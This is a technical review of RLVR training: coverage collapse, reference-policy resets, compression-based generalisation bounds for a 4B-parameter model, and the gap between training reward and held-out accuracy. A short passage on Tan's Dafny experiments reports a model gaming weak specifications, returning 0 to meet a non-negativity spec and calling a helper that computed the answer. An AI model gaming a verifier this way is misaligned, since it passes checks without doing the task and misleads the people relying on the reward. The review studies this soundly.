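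In single training runs with Qwen3-8B, BOLT reached 61.96% on MATH in 13.8 hours and GRPO reached 61.37% in 55.7 hours. Weighting answers from the same sampling policy by their raw rewards gave 58.36%. The lower score with raw rewards supports BOLT's choice of weights, but the size of the difference is uncertain because each method was run only once. The logs contain no direct measurements of coverage, so we cannot tell from them which error in the chain limited any run.

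### Sampling again from the improved policy

The proposed remedy is to refresh the sampler by making the fine-tuned policy the new reference and drawing new answers from it. If every update were exact, K rounds at temperature β would give the same policy as one round at β/K, but the later samples would come from better policies. With an initial pass rate of 0.01 and β = 0.5, four rounds of 16 rollouts would have pass rates of 0.01, 0.07, 0.36 and 0.80. The chance of getting no correct answer in 64 rollouts would be nearly zero, compared with 53% if all 64 came from the original policy.

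Real updates are not exact, though. If the first 16 rollouts all fail, which happens 85% of the time, they provide no signal for improving the policy on that prompt, so any gain in the second round has to come from other prompts. Shu and colleagues allow for inexact updates by subtracting their distance from the exact ones, which could cancel the whole improvement in this case.

Refreshed sampling raised the best checkpoint's accuracy in all four comparisons, for example from 90.67% to 91.69% for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The two methods did not have equal budgets, so refreshing may not be the only cause of the improvement.

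### Coverage collapse

GRPO refreshes its sampler continually, but this helps only if the current policy keeps producing correct answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that it may stop doing so while its reward rises. (This is a different Huang from the lead author of *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*.) They measure coverage by

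C_π = E_{x∼D} [ 1 / π(best answers | x) ]

which is the average number of attempts needed to get an answer with the highest possible reward, so lower is better. With 0/1 rewards and solvable problems, it is the average of 1/p(x). If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and half 0.01, C_π is 51.

Their main negative result concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind GRPO. They construct a problem with one prompt, a separate weight for each answer and a base model with C_π of at most 6. Training uses exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. Before the policy settles within ε of the best reward, C_π rises to exp(Θ(1/√ε)), where Θ omits constant factors. The number of steps needed to settle there is at least proportional to that value. If the constant were 1, reducing ε from 1/64 to 1/1,024 would raise the peak of C_π from about 3,000 to about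 8 × 10¹³.

A smaller example shows how the collapse can start. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.70 and 0.13. The gradient for each answer's weight is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.835. The gradient is 0.028 for the best answer and 0.081 for the second-best, which has the larger gradient because the policy samples it more often. For a small step, the probabilities change in proportion to −0.003, +0.023 and −0.020. The expected reward rises, but the best answer becomes less likely.

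When several prompts share weights, expected reward can rise while coverage worsens. If the pass rates on two prompts go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.02, the expected reward J rises from 0.500 to 0.505 while C_π goes from 2 to about 26. This cannot happen in the same way with a single prompt and a 0/1 reward, because the expected reward is then the pass rate itself. The theorem shows that rising reward does not guarantee good coverage in general, but its construction does not establish how often this problem occurs in RLVR.

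### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty towards the base model fails to prevent the collapse because β has to be small, of order ε, for the policy to get within ε of the best reward. Such a weak penalty also lets the policy drift away from the best answers. Huang and colleagues therefore keep β large and reset the reference to the current policy after each round. The target for round t + 1 is

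π_t(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_t(x)

where Z_t(x) is the normaliser for π_t. Exact updates would follow the same path as refreshed BOLT. After T rounds, the shortfall from the best reward would be at most β·log(C_base)/T, where C_base is C_π for the base model, and coverage would improve at every step.

The main theorem allows for inexact updates. If the KL divergence of each new policy from its target is at most

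1 / ( 64 · C_base · T² · log(eT) )

then the final shortfall is at most β·log(2C_base)/T. For a share of prompts of at least 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)), every policy in the run also gives the best answers at least half the probability that the base model gave them.

With C_base = 51 and β = 1, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 takes 47 rounds. The permitted divergence is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per round, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 77% of prompts. A divergence that small is unrealistic for answers thousands of tokens long.

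Huang and colleagues derive a sample count from the theorem by analysing a simplified version of proximal policy optimisation without clipping. They assume a linear reward and a policy with d fixed features, much as Li and colleagues do. Each round draws a new batch and reuses it for many gradient steps. The batch size is of order (d + log(T/δ)) divided by the permitted divergence, and the strong penalty keeps likelihood ratios within a constant range, which limits the noise in the estimated gradient. For rewards of size 1, the total number of rollouts is of order C_base·d/ε³, or about 5 × 10⁷ when d = 1,000. Inserting the explicit tolerance into the batch-size formula gives more than 10¹², so the constants and logarithms have a large effect.

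The guarantee for a clipped version doesn't need the linear assumption, but it requires a finite class of policies. The logarithm of the number of policies replaces d, which reintroduces the union bound's penalty for the number of candidates. Both versions draw new prompts from the source in every round, so with a fixed training list the guarantee would apply to Ĵ_m instead of J.

The evidence from practice for the remedy is mixed. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's training periodically reset the reference policy, but that DAPO trained successfully without a KL penalty. Common recipes also take only one to four gradient steps per batch, whereas the theory requires solving each round accurately. It is still unknown whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

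### Which quantities a developer can measure

Neither approach gives a numerical guarantee for a real language model. Stability explains how a model with billions of weights can have a small gap, but no one can check γ over every possible pair of training lists. Retraining with some of the prompts swapped out would measure the average gain from training on a prompt, but scoring the original policy on new prompts estimates the same gap without a second run.

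Coverage is easier to measure, because a developer can sample the base model before training begins, but C_base is hard to estimate. If the base model fails a prompt 64 times out of 64, its pass rate on that prompt is below 4.6% with 95% confidence but could be zero, so 1/p(x) could be arbitrarily large. A developer can instead measure the share of prompts with at least one pass in 64 attempts. This share lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 held-out prompts applies. Measuring it before and after training takes 128,000 rollouts. If the share fell clearly while average reward rose, that would be direct evidence that the policy had lost coverage.

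## A computed bound for a four-billion-parameter model

The description-length bound is useful when the update is small enough. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They compressed each update to less than a kilobyte and computed a lower bound on J at 95% confidence. Across the four domains, the bound is 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy.

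The investment firm Bridgewater Associates sponsored part of the research through its AIA Labs, which two of the three authors, Alur and Kang, list as an affiliation. AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) presents the results to a wider audience and argues that companies hesitate to use fine-tuned models on proprietary data without a guarantee. The sponsor so has an interest in the result, but anyone can recompute the penalties from the figures in the paper. The measured accuracies depend on the team's own runs, for which it has released code, data and models.

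### Where the two ideas came from

The proof combines two older ideas. One is reparameterisation, which rewrites a random process as a fixed function of separate random noise. Huan Wang and colleagues used it in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but Zhu and colleagues note that those results cover only small networks in simulation.

The other is the compression bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) computed such bounds for models of up to 849 million parameters in pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The pre-training loss has no upper limit, so the paper smoothed the model's predictions to give it one. RLVR doesn't need this step because its reward is already bounded, but its compression bound also has to cover the rollout error, which pre-training doesn't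 have.

Zhu and colleagues call their bounds the first non-vacuous ones for RLVR at the billion-parameter scale. The claim does not extend to reinforcement learning as a whole, where *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, for instance, reports non-vacuous certificates for continuous control tasks.

### Separating the noise from the weights

A language model normally samples a token by drawing from its probabilities, so the randomness and the weights are mixed together. The Gumbel-max trick separates them. For each token v in the vocabulary, draw a random number ξ_v from the Gumbel distribution, which does not depend on the model. Then choose the token with the largest value of

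log p_v + ξ_v

where p_v is the model's probability for that token at the chosen temperature. This selects token v with probability exactly p_v. To see why, write ξ_v as −log E_v, where E_v is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. The largest log p_v + ξ_v then belongs to the token with the smallest E_v/p_v. Dividing by p_v turns E_v into a waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_v, and among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate.

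For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the noise is −0.2 and 0.9. The sums of log-probability and noise are −0.56 and −0.30, so the model outputs the second token. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and the noise stays the same, the sums become −0.42 and −0.71, and the model outputs the first.

Repeating this at every position makes the whole answer a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights:

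y = g(x, ξ; π)

A rollout of up to T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens needs T × V noise values. With 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 410 million values per answer, but nobody has to store them, because ordinary sampling gives answers with the same distribution. The proof uses the noise to compare all possible policies on the same random draws.

The trick also covers tasks with several turns. In the database task, the model can send exploratory queries and read the results before answering. The database always returns the same result for the same query, so the full exchange is still a function of the prompt, noise and weights. If the environment is also random, its noise must be a separate input that does not depend on the policy. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools whose behaviour changes between training and deployment.

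### The theorem and its proof

Let K be the number of bits that describe a policy's update from the base model, and R the length of the interval that contains the reward (1 for a 0/1 reward). Theorem 1 then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all policies at once,

J(π) ≥ Ĵ_{m,n}(π) − R · (1 + 1/√n) · √( (K·log 2 + 2·log K + log(2/δ)) / (2m) )

The proof takes the two parts of the generalisation gap in turn:

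1. *Prompt error.* For one fixed policy, the m pass rates are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Each policy gets a share of the failure probability δ/2 according to its prior, as in the union bound with unequal shares. The prior is at least 2^(−K)/K², which supplies the terms K·log 2 and 2·log K.
2. *Rollout error.* Given the prompts, the mn rewards are independent because every rollout has its own noise. The same argument with mn in place of m, and the other half of δ, gives a margin smaller by a factor of √n.
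3. *Sum.* Adding the two margins gives the factor 1 + 1/√n, and the shares of the failure probability add up to at most δ.

(The last line of the printed proof has the inequality pointing the wrong way. Hoeffding's inequality is symmetric, so the theorem still holds.)

Only step 2 needs the Gumbel noise, because it covers every policy on the same rollouts. Scoring a finished model with new rollouts needs no union bound for the rollout error, and therefore no reparameterisation. The theorem is more general than this application requires.

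### Scoring a sample of the training prompts

Computing Ĵ_{m,n} for mathematics with n = 64 would take about 29 million rollouts. Zhu and colleagues instead scored the student on m₀ = 4,096 training prompts drawn at random, with 64 rollouts on each. Their corollary divides δ into three parts, and subtracts a further

R · √( log(3/δ) / (2m₀) )

while log(2/δ) in the theorem becomes log(3/δ). Once the training set and rollouts are fixed, each prompt has a fixed average score, so drawing prompts from the list is ordinary sampling from a finite population. K does not appear in this term, because the developer fixes the policy before drawing the sample. At 95% confidence, the extra term is 2.2 points.

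Bridgewater AIA Labs gives the sample size as 14,096, but the right number is almost certainly 4,096. A sample size of 14,096 would reduce the term to 1.2 points and the smallest total penalty to about 4.9 points, below the 6 points given in both accounts.

### A large teacher and a tiny student

The bound depends on the final update and its score, and any search procedure may produce that update. Zhu and colleagues use this in Progressive RLVR, which trains a large update first and then a small one.

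The teacher is the large LoRA update, with rank 64. Its training ran for 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, and used an importance-weighted objective without a KL penalty.

The small model, the student, learns by on-policy distillation. It generates its own answers, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in them. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models token by token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 1,000 signals, whereas a verifier gives a single pass or fail. This stage also lasted 200 steps, with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

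The student's update uses TinyLoRA, a method that Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed to reduce the number of trained values far below LoRA's minimum. For each weight matrix W, it computes a truncated singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, which keeps only the strongest directions in which W stretches its input. The update is

ΔW = U·Σ·(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)·Vᵀ

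where P₁, …, P_u are fixed random matrices and only the numbers v₁, …, v_u are trained. U, Σ and V follow from the base model, so like the seed for the random matrices they add nothing to the description length. Zhu and colleagues kept 16 directions and trained 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 numbers in total.

Morris and colleagues provide independent evidence that updates this small can work. They raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters with GRPO, and to 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. They suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store irrelevant details of the worked answers, whereas a 0/1 reward carries at most one bit per rollout, which concerns only success. On-policy distillation differs from the supervised fine-tuning in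 that experiment because the student trains on its own answers.

They also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and noted that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. So a short update may be enough because the base model already contains most of what the task requires.

### From 3,984 numbers to 7,726 bits

After training, Zhu and colleagues rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels. A fixed-length code would need 3 bits per number, or 11,952 bits in total. They instead used an adaptive code, which assigns short strings to common levels and comes within about 24 bits of the minimum length set by the level frequencies. In mathematics and database queries, the values are spread over the levels and take about 1.9 bits each. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the values fall on a single level near zero,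 and the average is under 1 bit per value.

The five levels themselves take 80 bits, at 16 bits per level, and the choice among ten possible numbers of levels takes 4 more. For mathematics, this gives

7,642 + 80 + 4 = 7,726 bits

or 966 bytes. The adaptive code matters quite a lot. With the fixed-length code, the penalty for prompt error in mathematics would be 9.6 points instead of 7.7, and in programming 9.1 instead of 4.9.

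Rounding more finely preserves more of the student's accuracy but lengthens the description. With 64 levels and a fixed-length code, the mathematics update would take 24,932 bits, and the penalty for prompt error would be 13.8 points. With only two levels, the update loses so much accuracy that the bound collapses.

### The penalties in each domain

For mathematics, the numerator under the square root is 7,726 × 0.693 + 17.9 + 4.1 = 5,377. Dividing by 2 × 456,285 and taking the square root gives 0.0768, or 7.7 points for prompt error. The rollout error is an eighth of that, because √64 = 8, and the sample of 4,096 prompts adds its 2.2 points. The same calculation for the other domains, which the paper does not tabulate, gives:

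| Domain | Training prompts | Bits | Prompt error | Rollout error | Sampling of prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

(Penalties are in percentage points, and rounding affects the last row's sum.)

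The totals agree with the published range of 6 to 11 points, but the prompt-error term does not fully match the paper's text. The text puts this term, which it calls the extrinsic penalty, at 7 to 8 points in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The formula gives a value in that range only for mathematics. Adding the sampling term would bring programming to 7.1 and general knowledge to 7.7, but it would also raise mathematics to 9.9, so neither calculation matches the text in all three domains. The discrepancy does not affect the totals.

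The sampling term needs a small correction. The main penalty includes 4 bits to cover the choice among ten numbers of levels, but the sampling term still assumes a single policy fixed before the sample. Covering all ten raises the sampling term from 2.2 to 2.8 points. The separate rollout term is unnecessary, however, because the rollouts are new, so one application of Hoeffding's inequality to the sampled prompts' averages covers both sampling and rollout error. With both changes, the total for mathematics falls to 10.5 points, so the published limit still holds.

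An appendix repeats the database calculation for the training reward, which ranges from −1 to 1. It reports a lower limit of 0.56 for a student that scores 0.64, a gap of 0.08. Since R is 2 for this reward, the corollary gives a gap of 0.12 and a limit of 0.52. The printed limit is therefore slightly too high, but the conclusion still holds because the base model scores 0.04.

### How much of the improvement the limits guarantee

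The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues calculate that the updates are on average 14,796 times more compressible. In the database task, the lower limit on the student's accuracy is only about 8 points below the teacher's accuracy. In the other three domains, distillation and rounding reduce accuracy by 6 to 11 points before any penalty for generalisation, so the limit is roughly 14 to 22 points below the teacher's accuracy.

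The comparison sets a lower limit on the trained policy's accuracy against the base model's measured accuracy. If the base model's score also comes from 4,096 prompts, its true accuracy could be about 2 points higher, which would reduce the smallest guaranteed improvement from 9 points to about 7. The bound would still guarantee a gain over the base model, which is a much stronger result than being non-vacuous in the usual sense, since that only requires a lower limit above zero.

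The improvement may include learning the output format. The verifier accepts a general-knowledge answer only if it is in a box, and a database answer only if it is between particular tags. The base model scores very low on database queries, so learning the format could produce a large gain there. The bound guarantees accuracy under the verifier's rules and does not distinguish better reasoning from better formatting.

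The ablations test whether each stage is necessary. Training TinyLoRA directly with RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average. In mathematics, distillation also reached training rewards 10% higher than direct RLVR after the same number of steps. That count excludes the 200 steps used to train the teacher, so part of the advantage may come from more total training. Rank-1 LoRA gave only vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, its guaranteed accuracy was only slightly above random guessing and below the base model's accuracy.

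### Limits for other domains

Zhu and colleagues also scored each student on the three domains it had not trained on. Because these prompts had no influence on the student, the bound has no description-length term, and the paper's second theorem is a one-sided form of the two-step Hoeffding bound for a fixed policy. With 4,096 prompts and 64 rollouts per prompt, the penalty is 2.4 points.

All twelve lower limits are above zero, and nine exceed the base model's accuracy in the domain tested. Mathematics was the best domain to train on. It produced gains in every other domain, the largest being 25.9 points in general knowledge. General knowledge improved whichever domain the student had trained on. Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains, which either made little difference to its limit or lowered it. In the worst case, the student trained on database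 queries had a limit for mathematics 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy, but this does not establish a decline because the limit already includes the penalty. For database queries, students trained on other domains all had limits below 13%, although training on mathematics still produced a gain.

Each limit holds with 95% probability on its own. For all twelve to hold together with that probability, the penalty rises to 3.1 points, which could change the result for pairs with a very small margin over the base model. The paper interprets the gains from mathematics as a sign that reasoning skills transfer widely. Practice in following answer-format instructions could also explain the gains, since mathematics and general knowledge both require a boxed answer.

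### The guarantee covers the student

This calculation gives no guarantee for the teacher, which a developer might deploy because it is more accurate. The teacher's own description is far too long to give a useful bound.

One could try to infer the teacher's gap from the student's. Li and He (2026) model both training runs as random processes and bound the student's gap from above and below using the teacher's gap and the divergence between the processes. A guarantee for the teacher would require estimating that divergence for the actual runs, and the statistical assumptions behind the bounds would have to hold. Zhu and colleagues do not estimate the divergence. The developer can avoid this problem by scoring the teacher directly on a held-out set.

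The paper also acknowledges the four-billion-parameter scale as a limit. No one has yet shown that updates to models with hundreds of billions of parameters can be compressed this far without losing accuracy, but there are reasons to think they can be. The base model is part of the decoder, so its size adds nothing to the description length. Morris et al. found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to approach their best performance, and Lotfi et al. found that larger pre-trained models were more compressible and had better bounds.

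### Most of the training set was never used for training

Each stage lasted 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it saw at most

200 × 64 = 12,800 prompts

This is 2.8% of the mathematics set and 0.5% of the database set. If distillation used different prompts from the teacher's training, the two stages together saw at most 25,600, or 5.6% of the mathematics set. (The search over three learning rates could raise the share if each run saw different prompts. With three runs in both stages, it would be at most 17%.)

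So only about 230 of the 4,096 mathematics prompts used for scoring had influenced the student. The nominal training score in the bound is therefore mostly a held-out score, and it should differ little from the accuracy on new prompts. A small difference is weak evidence about memorisation, because the student had never seen most of the scored problems.

The theorem still holds, because it covers any procedure that could have used all m prompts. But the bound is tight because m includes prompts that training never used. If the team had collected only the 25,600 prompts that the two stages could use, the same 7,726-bit update would have a prompt-error penalty of 32 points instead of 7.7.

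Knowing that most prompts were unused gives a better bound without any compression. Suppose the policy saw a share f of the list. Even if it solved every prompt it had seen, its average over the full list can exceed its average over the unseen prompts by at most f. For the mathematics student, the total penalty is then at most

5.6 + 2.2 + 0.2 = 8.0 points

where 2.2 is the sampling term and 0.2 the Hoeffding margin for the roughly 430,000 unseen prompts. For the uncompressed teacher, f is 2.8% and the total is 5.2 points. Both figures assume that the order of the prompts was random and that the runs with different learning rates used the same prompts, as a shared seed would ensure. Neither figure appears in the paper.

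Zhu and colleagues report that 200 steps were enough for their runs to converge. In a longer run that went through the entire list several times, f would be 1 and this shortcut would be useless, but the description-length penalty would still be 10.9 points for an update of the same size.

### Comparison with a held-out set

Setting aside 4,096 mathematics prompts before training would remove 0.9% of the list. The fixed-policy bound would then give a penalty of 2.4 points, less than a quarter of the main bound's 10.9. The held-out score would also apply to the teacher and to any other policy, however long its description.

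A team that keeps consulting a held-out set gradually fits its choices to that set, whereas the description-length bound covers every update in advance. This is the most practical argument for a bound on training prompts, but the union bound for a held-out set grows very slowly with the number of candidate policies. With 4,096 prompts, the one-sided margin reaches 10.9 points only after about 10⁴¹ candidates. If the team picked the best of 50 policies in each round, and each choice determined the next 50, it would take about 24 rounds to reach that many possible policies.

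A compression bound is of little use when data are scarce, even though it leaves every prompt available for training. With 17,000 training prompts, the 7,726-bit update would have a prompt-error penalty of 40 points, while 1,000 held-out prompts give a one-sided margin of 3.9 points.

Much smaller updates improve this comparison. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, which take 208 bits. With the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, the prompt-error penalty would be about 10 points if the code were fixed in advance and the problems were new to the base model. That is close to the result for mathematics, which used sixty times as many prompts, but still wider than the held-out margin.

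The strongest reason to compute a compression bound is that it helps explain how the student generalises, even if a held-out set gives a better estimate of its accuracy. A held-out score can show that a policy does well on new prompts, but not why. If an update of less than a kilobyte gives a lower bound on accuracy well above the base model's accuracy, then much of the improvement comes from a change too small to store the answers.

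Zhu and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards "verified specialization", in which a company fine-tunes a model for one task and obtains a lower bound on its accuracy before deployment. A held-out set already gives such a bound for the same distribution, with a smaller penalty and without replacing the teacher with a weaker student.

### Prompts that are not independent

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the prompts are independent draws from their source and that the base model has not seen them. The second assumption could fail for general knowledge as well as for mathematics, because the general-knowledge set includes well-known benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, which the model may have seen in pre-training. Holding out part of the same public collection would not help, since the base model could have seen the held-out questions too. Questions written after pre-training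 would avoid the problem.

Related prompts violate the first condition. If every mathematics problem belonged to a group of four close variants, the number of independent units would be a quarter of 456,285, and the penalty for prompt error would double from 7.7 to about 15 points. The amount of duplication is unknown here, but the mathematics prompts come from a large compiled collection, and programs that generate problems often produce several versions of the same one.

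The database set shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Its 2,544,390 queries concern 16,583 databases, an average of 153 queries per database. Queries about the same database share its tables and column names, so a policy that understands one may do well on many. If the developer wants a guarantee for new databases, the databases are the independent units. With 16,583 units of equal size, the prompt-error term becomes

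√( 5,558 / 33,166 ) = 0.41

or 41 points instead of 3.3. Unequal numbers of queries per database would make it larger still. The student's accuracy is more than 50 points above the base model's, so the limit could remain above the base model's accuracy even then, but it would no longer be close to the student's.

Held-out queries need the same adjustment. A random selection of 4,096 queries would draw on many databases that also appear in training, so it would test new questions about familiar databases. To test performance on new databases, the developer has to hold out whole databases. Holding out a thousand, weighted equally, would give a one-sided margin of 3.9 points, about a tenth of the compression penalty for the same target.

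The relevance of the 41-point figure depends on how the model will be used. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own databases may only want to know how well the model will handle new questions about those same databases. If the questions about each database are independent draws, the 2.5 million queries are the right units, and the published penalty of 6 points applies. The paper's experiment used synthetic queries, so the company would still need a sample of its employees' actual questions to get a guarantee that covers such questions.

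## Training and held-out accuracy in actual runs

Papers on RLVR usually plot a run's average reward on training batches and its accuracy on a validation set. The distance between the two curves is the generalisation gap only if both use the same policy, reward, prompt source and sampling settings. Few published runs meet all these conditions.

### Reading the two curves

During the first pass through the training set, before any prompt repeats, the training curve measures held-out accuracy, so any difference between it and the validation curve has a cause other than overfitting.

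The validation problems may also come from a different source and be easier or harder than the training problems. A constant difference in difficulty distorts the gap between the curves, but it mostly cancels when we compare how far each curve moved between two checkpoints.

Sampling temperature is harder to correct for. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, for example, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled training answers at temperature 1 but scored held-out problems with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Suppose that, in both the training and held-out sets, a policy gives the right answer 80% of the time on 70% of problems, and 10% of the time on the rest, where its most likely answer is wrong. Sampling gives an average score of 59%, while always choosing the most likely answer gives 70%. If further training raises the 80% to 98% and lowers the 10% to 1%, the sampled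 training score rises to 69% and the greedy validation score stays at 70%. The rising training curve and flat validation curve look like overfitting, although the policy would perform equally well on both sets under the same decoding method. This kind of sharpening can raise the sampled score only as far as the greedy score.

Finally, the scores are noisy. Under the normal approximation, the 95% margin of error for a single score can reach about 18 points on a test of 30 problems and 4 points on a test of 500, and a point on the training curve may be calculated from only 16 prompts. Reporting the checkpoint with the highest validation score also biases the result upward.

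### Twenty passes through MATH

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes on the MATH training set of 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. During the first five passes, success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 both rose. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%.

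Subtracting validation accuracy from training success gives a gap of about −3 points after five passes and +5 after twenty. The negative value suggests that the two scores are not fully comparable, perhaps because of differences in sampling settings or difficulty. Training success rose by 8.4 points while validation accuracy hardly moved, and these changes are more informative than the gap itself. If the validation answers were sampled at a lower temperature, sharpening could explain the rise in training success up to 72%. The last five points would need another explanation, such as learning that applies only to the training problems. With 500 validation problems, a true gain of about two points could go undetected, but a gain of eight probably would not.

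The share of problems on which at least seven of the eight rollouts passed grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so by the end most of the training effort went to problems from which the model had little left to learn.

The last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two other mathematics benchmarks, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues explain the drop by noting that a problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated pass rate of 1/8, which already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on answers that were already likely under the policy.

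But the estimate of 1/8 can be far too high for an individual problem. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.001 has a 0.8% chance of producing a success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 23%. In a large training set, some problems with a single success will have pass rates this low. An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the argument better. When they restricted updates to problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Updates on problems with higher success rates produced declines, which grew with the success rate.

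### Thirteen passes through 618 verification tasks

Each program in the Dafny programming language comes with a formal specification, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny tasks and validated it on 265 others from the same collection. On both sets, a program earned 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise.

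The validation reward was 0.022 before training and peaked at 0.581 at step 430, after 11.3 passes, when the training reward was 0.595. By step 500, after 13.2 passes, the training reward had risen to 0.752 and the validation reward had fallen to 0.539, widening the gap from 1 point to 21.

The training and validation figures are both uncertain. Each training batch had 16 prompts, so if the two training figures come from single batches, each has a standard error of about 10 points. The validation peak is the best of about 100 evaluations, each with one answer per task and a standard error of 3 points, so chance may have raised the peak and may explain part of the later 4-point fall. Tan's full curves show validation below training on average, which makes a real gap likely, but these figures give only a rough estimate of its size.

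Tan also found that the model was exploiting weak specifications. One task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Other specifications contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The validation tasks had the same weaknesses, so these tricks raised both curves. The close agreement at step 430 therefore shows that the model's behaviour carried over to new tasks, but not that it was good programming.

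For a second run, Tan used a language model's ratings to remove tasks with unfaithful, leaky or trivial specifications, which left 919 tasks for training and 230 for testing. The held-out reward peaked at 0.247 after 5.7 passes and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the policy had become worse on both sets of tasks, which could look like overfitting from the held-out curve alone.

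### Higher training reward with similar test accuracy

In another experiment, two training methods reached similar test accuracy with very different training rewards. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard GRPO with a restricted version on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Every ten steps, the restricted version took the total change to each weight matrix since the start of training, kept only its rank-1 component (the strongest single direction of that change), and continued from there.

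Standard GRPO produced clearly higher training reward but only marginally higher test accuracy with both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting. They argue that the discarded part of the update raises the reward on training problems without improving reasoning on new ones.

The comparison supports this account only if the training prompts repeat and both scores use the same sampling settings. If training made only one pass through the prompts, overfitting to them could not explain the extra reward. Sharpening might explain it instead, because standard GRPO could make the policy more consistent, which could raise a sampled training score without changing a greedy test score. The repeated interruptions to training in the restricted version could also lower its reward during each ten-step window.

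The discarded components also had some use. When Ye and colleagues reduced one finished 7-billion-parameter model to its rank-1 update, its score on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, fell from 77.4 to 73.2, a loss that test accuracy on a single puzzle could not have revealed.

### Verified code with matching curves

Ma and colleagues also trained models to write verified programs, but used a check that rejects changes to the specification and gave partial credit for each part of a proof. For their largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they used 626 training tasks and 124 held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The main runs with this model lasted 110 to 185 steps with 16 to 32 tasks per step, or about three to nine passes through the training set. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5% at the best checkpoint.

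They report that training reward and held-out success moved together throughout the main runs. Because the reward includes partial credit and the success rate does not, this agreement in direction gives no figure for the gap. Their logs allow a closer comparison. A second, frozen model rewrote the proofs in each submission, and Ma and colleagues recorded success with and without its help:

| DafnyBench episodes | Solved without help | Solved with help |
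|---|---|---|
| Training (16,250) | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| Held-out (1,589) | 61.9% | 72.3% |

Success was slightly higher on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks, so no positive gap is visible. But greedy decoding may have raised the held-out score, and the figures pool episodes from early and late in training, which would make a gap that opened near the end look smaller.

The results on SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real bug reports in Python projects, need more caution. The held-out success rate rose from 56.3% to 100% for writing verified programs and from 3.1% to 68.8% for repairing proofs. The paper lists 109 held-out tasks for the first and 58 for the second, but no whole number of successes gives 56.3% of 109 or 3.1% of 58. All four rates fit a sample of 32 tasks. If 32 is the right number, the perfect score has an exact 95% lower limit of 89%, without adjusting for picking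 the best checkpoint.

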